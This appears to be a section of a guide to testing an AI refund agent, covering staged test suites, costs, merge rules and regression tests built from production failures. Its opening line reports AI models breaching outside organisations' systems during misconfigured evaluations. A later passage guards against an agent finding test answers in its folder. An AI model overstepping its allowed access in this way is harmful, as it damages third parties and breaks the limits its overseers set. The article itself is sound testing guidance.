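Realistic tests can affect real systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had breached three outside organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations.

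When a test fails, someone has to read the transcript to find out why. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* recommends sorting failures by whether they arose in the task, the recorded evidence, the grader or the agent. For example, an agent might refuse a day-30 refund because it miscounted the days or because the test's clock was in another time zone, and only the miscount is a reason to edit the prompt.

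It is also worth reading some passed trials, because a team that rereads only its failures will find only the mistakes that lowered its score. The developer can also test a grader by introducing an error into a correct run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* changed one entry that a successful τ-bench run had written to the database and confirmed that the score fell from 1 to 0. Changing the kettle refund to $400 should have the same effect.

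### When to run which tests

The suite now has 50 short tests: the smoke test, eight for the rules, five for boundaries, six where the agent should do nothing, ten rewordings, five for faults, nine combinations and six real failures. Four long conversations bring the total to 54. Running everything after every small edit would be slow, so the tests run in stages.

The costs below are rough. They assume 10 cents for a short refund conversation with a simulated customer and a judge, and $2 for a long one. For comparison, Bhardwaj ran 7,605 agent trials for $227, or about 3 cents each. Opus 4.5 cost about $2 per task on CORE-Bench, for a total of $87.16, according to *Claude Code*, a page of Princeton's agent leaderboard.

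| Stage | What runs | Trials | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every edit | Code tests with scripted model replies, then the smoke test three times | 3 | $0.30 |
| Before merging an edit into the shared version | 50 short tests, five times each | 250 | $25 |
| Every night | Four long conversations, ten times each | 40 | $80 |
| Limited release | The new prompt serves 20% of customers for a week | Real conversations | Staff time |
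| Full release | Automatic checks of every payment; people read 50 conversations a week | Real conversations | About four hours a week |

With 200 edits, 20 merges and 30 nights, a month of tests costs $60 + $500 + $2,400, or $2,960. The nightly long conversations make up four-fifths of that, so running them twice a week instead is the easiest way to save.

The first row follows the practice that Kohl and colleagues adapt from ordinary software, in which quick tests of small parts must pass before slower tests of the whole system begin. Testing the code that counts the days since delivery doesn't require a language model.

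The developer also needs a rule for blocking a merge, such as blocking it if any test fails at least twice in five runs. Requiring a perfect score would be too strict, because running 50 tests five times each makes 250 trials, and an agent that succeeds on 98% of trials has less than a 1% chance of passing them all (0.98^250). Even under the looser rule, that agent would be blocked about one time in six, so the developer should rerun the failed test ten more times before blaming the edit. But a single forbidden payment should block the merge until someone has read the transcript.

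Bhardwaj adds a third verdict, "inconclusive", for cases with too few runs to decide, and suggests stopping a test as soon as the evidence is clear in either direction. In his experiments, stopping early cut the number of trials by 78%. He also claims savings of 100% from analysing recorded transcripts, but those transcripts came from the old prompt, so they can show which rules customers trigger but not how a new prompt will behave.

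These 250 trials can catch an edit that breaks a rule, but not a fall of two or three percentage points in the overall success rate. A limited release adds evidence from real customers. A database query can find any payment over $100, any second refund and any payment made without an identity check, so nobody has to work out the right answer to every conversation. A person still has to read the conversations to find other faults, such as wrongly refusing a customer.

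Anthropic's training material for Claude Code gives a worked example of testing a prompt change before merging it. An insurer's instructions to its coding agent include a line that forbids logging the full replies of its claims system. A colleague deletes the line to shorten the file. Another safeguard blocks any data field labelled as personal, which makes the deletion look safe, but it doesn't cover one free-text field that has no label. In the test, that field holds a customer's name and phone number, and the agent logs it. One of the five checks fails, so the line goes back in.

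The same material describes two precautions that are easy to forget. The software deletes the tests from the agent's working folder so the agent can't find the answers there. Developers also must not use a faster start-up mode for these runs, because it skips the instruction files that the suite is meant to test.

### Turning a production failure into a test

Suppose a customer pastes an email containing her sister's order number into the live refund agent. The agent checks the customer's own name and postcode, then refunds the sister's order. A daily query finds the mismatch.

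The developer saves the conversation and the database as they were before the payment, and replaces the personal details with invented ones. She then removes messages one by one until she has the shortest conversation in which the agent still fails. The agent should ask for the right order number and make no payment. She runs a reference solution to confirm that the grader accepts this behavior.

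Next she runs the test on the unchanged prompt. If it fails eight times out of ten, she has reproduced the fault. After she edits the prompt, ten straight passes are strong evidence that the edit worked, since they would almost never happen at the old failure rate. A rarer fault needs more runs. If the agent failed only 5% of the time, she would need 59 straight passes to rule out the old failure rate at the 95% level.

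The new test also needs a counterpart in which the pasted email contains the customer's own order number and the agent should pay. Otherwise, the developer might fix the fault by making the agent ignore every email that customers paste in. Both tests then stay in the suite. Anthropic suggests tracking how long a team takes to get from an incident to a permanent test.

### Whether the tests are worth their cost

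Anthropic says that 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures make a great start, and that teams put off testing because they think they need hundreds. It reasons that early edits often have large effects, which show up even in a small sample. A mature agent needs more tests and harder ones, because the remaining improvements are small.

That can become expensive. Bhardwaj considers a suite of 50 tasks with 100 runs each, for an agent that costs $5 to $15 per run. Checking one edit would cost $25,000 to $75,000, more than many teams spend running their agent for a month. The refund agent costs less to test because its conversations are short.

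There is a reasonable case for relying on daily use instead. Employees who use the agent every day notice faults that nobody thought to test for, and A/B tests measure the effect on customers. Prepared tests also take work to maintain. If the shop raises its limit to $150, several tests will fail an agent that behaves correctly. A faulty suite can also be badly misleading, as CORE-Bench shows. Anthropic first developed Claude Code using feedback from employees and users, and added tests later, beginning with narrow qualities such as concise answers. The makers of Bolt, a tool that builds apps, already had a widely used agent when they started building tests, and had a working test system three months later.

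Advocates of systematic testing reply that this approach stops working as the product grows. Anthropic describes teams that fix one fault and cause another. Tests can also let a team switch to a new model in days, when checking it might otherwise take weeks. A shop with 200 refund conversations a day would need about a month of A/B testing to detect a three-point drop like the one in the Claude Code example, and its customers would encounter every fault in the meantime.

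This reply is again based on Anthropic's experience rather than a controlled comparison, and Anthropic sells the model calls that tests use. Still, the argument is strong for an agent that handles money. If a bad edit makes the refund agent wrongly pay $60 in 2% of those 200 conversations, the shop loses $240 a day, and in about twelve days it loses as much as a month of tests costs. For an agent that drafts social media posts, which a person reads before they go out, daily use may be enough for a long time.

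The suite can save that money only if it contains the kind of request that the edit broke, so the choice of tests matters more than their number. A shop that is unsure could begin with the eight rule tests, the five boundary tests and seven failures from its support queue. Running each test three times would cost about $6. Support staff could write most of the tests, since they know what customers ask for.
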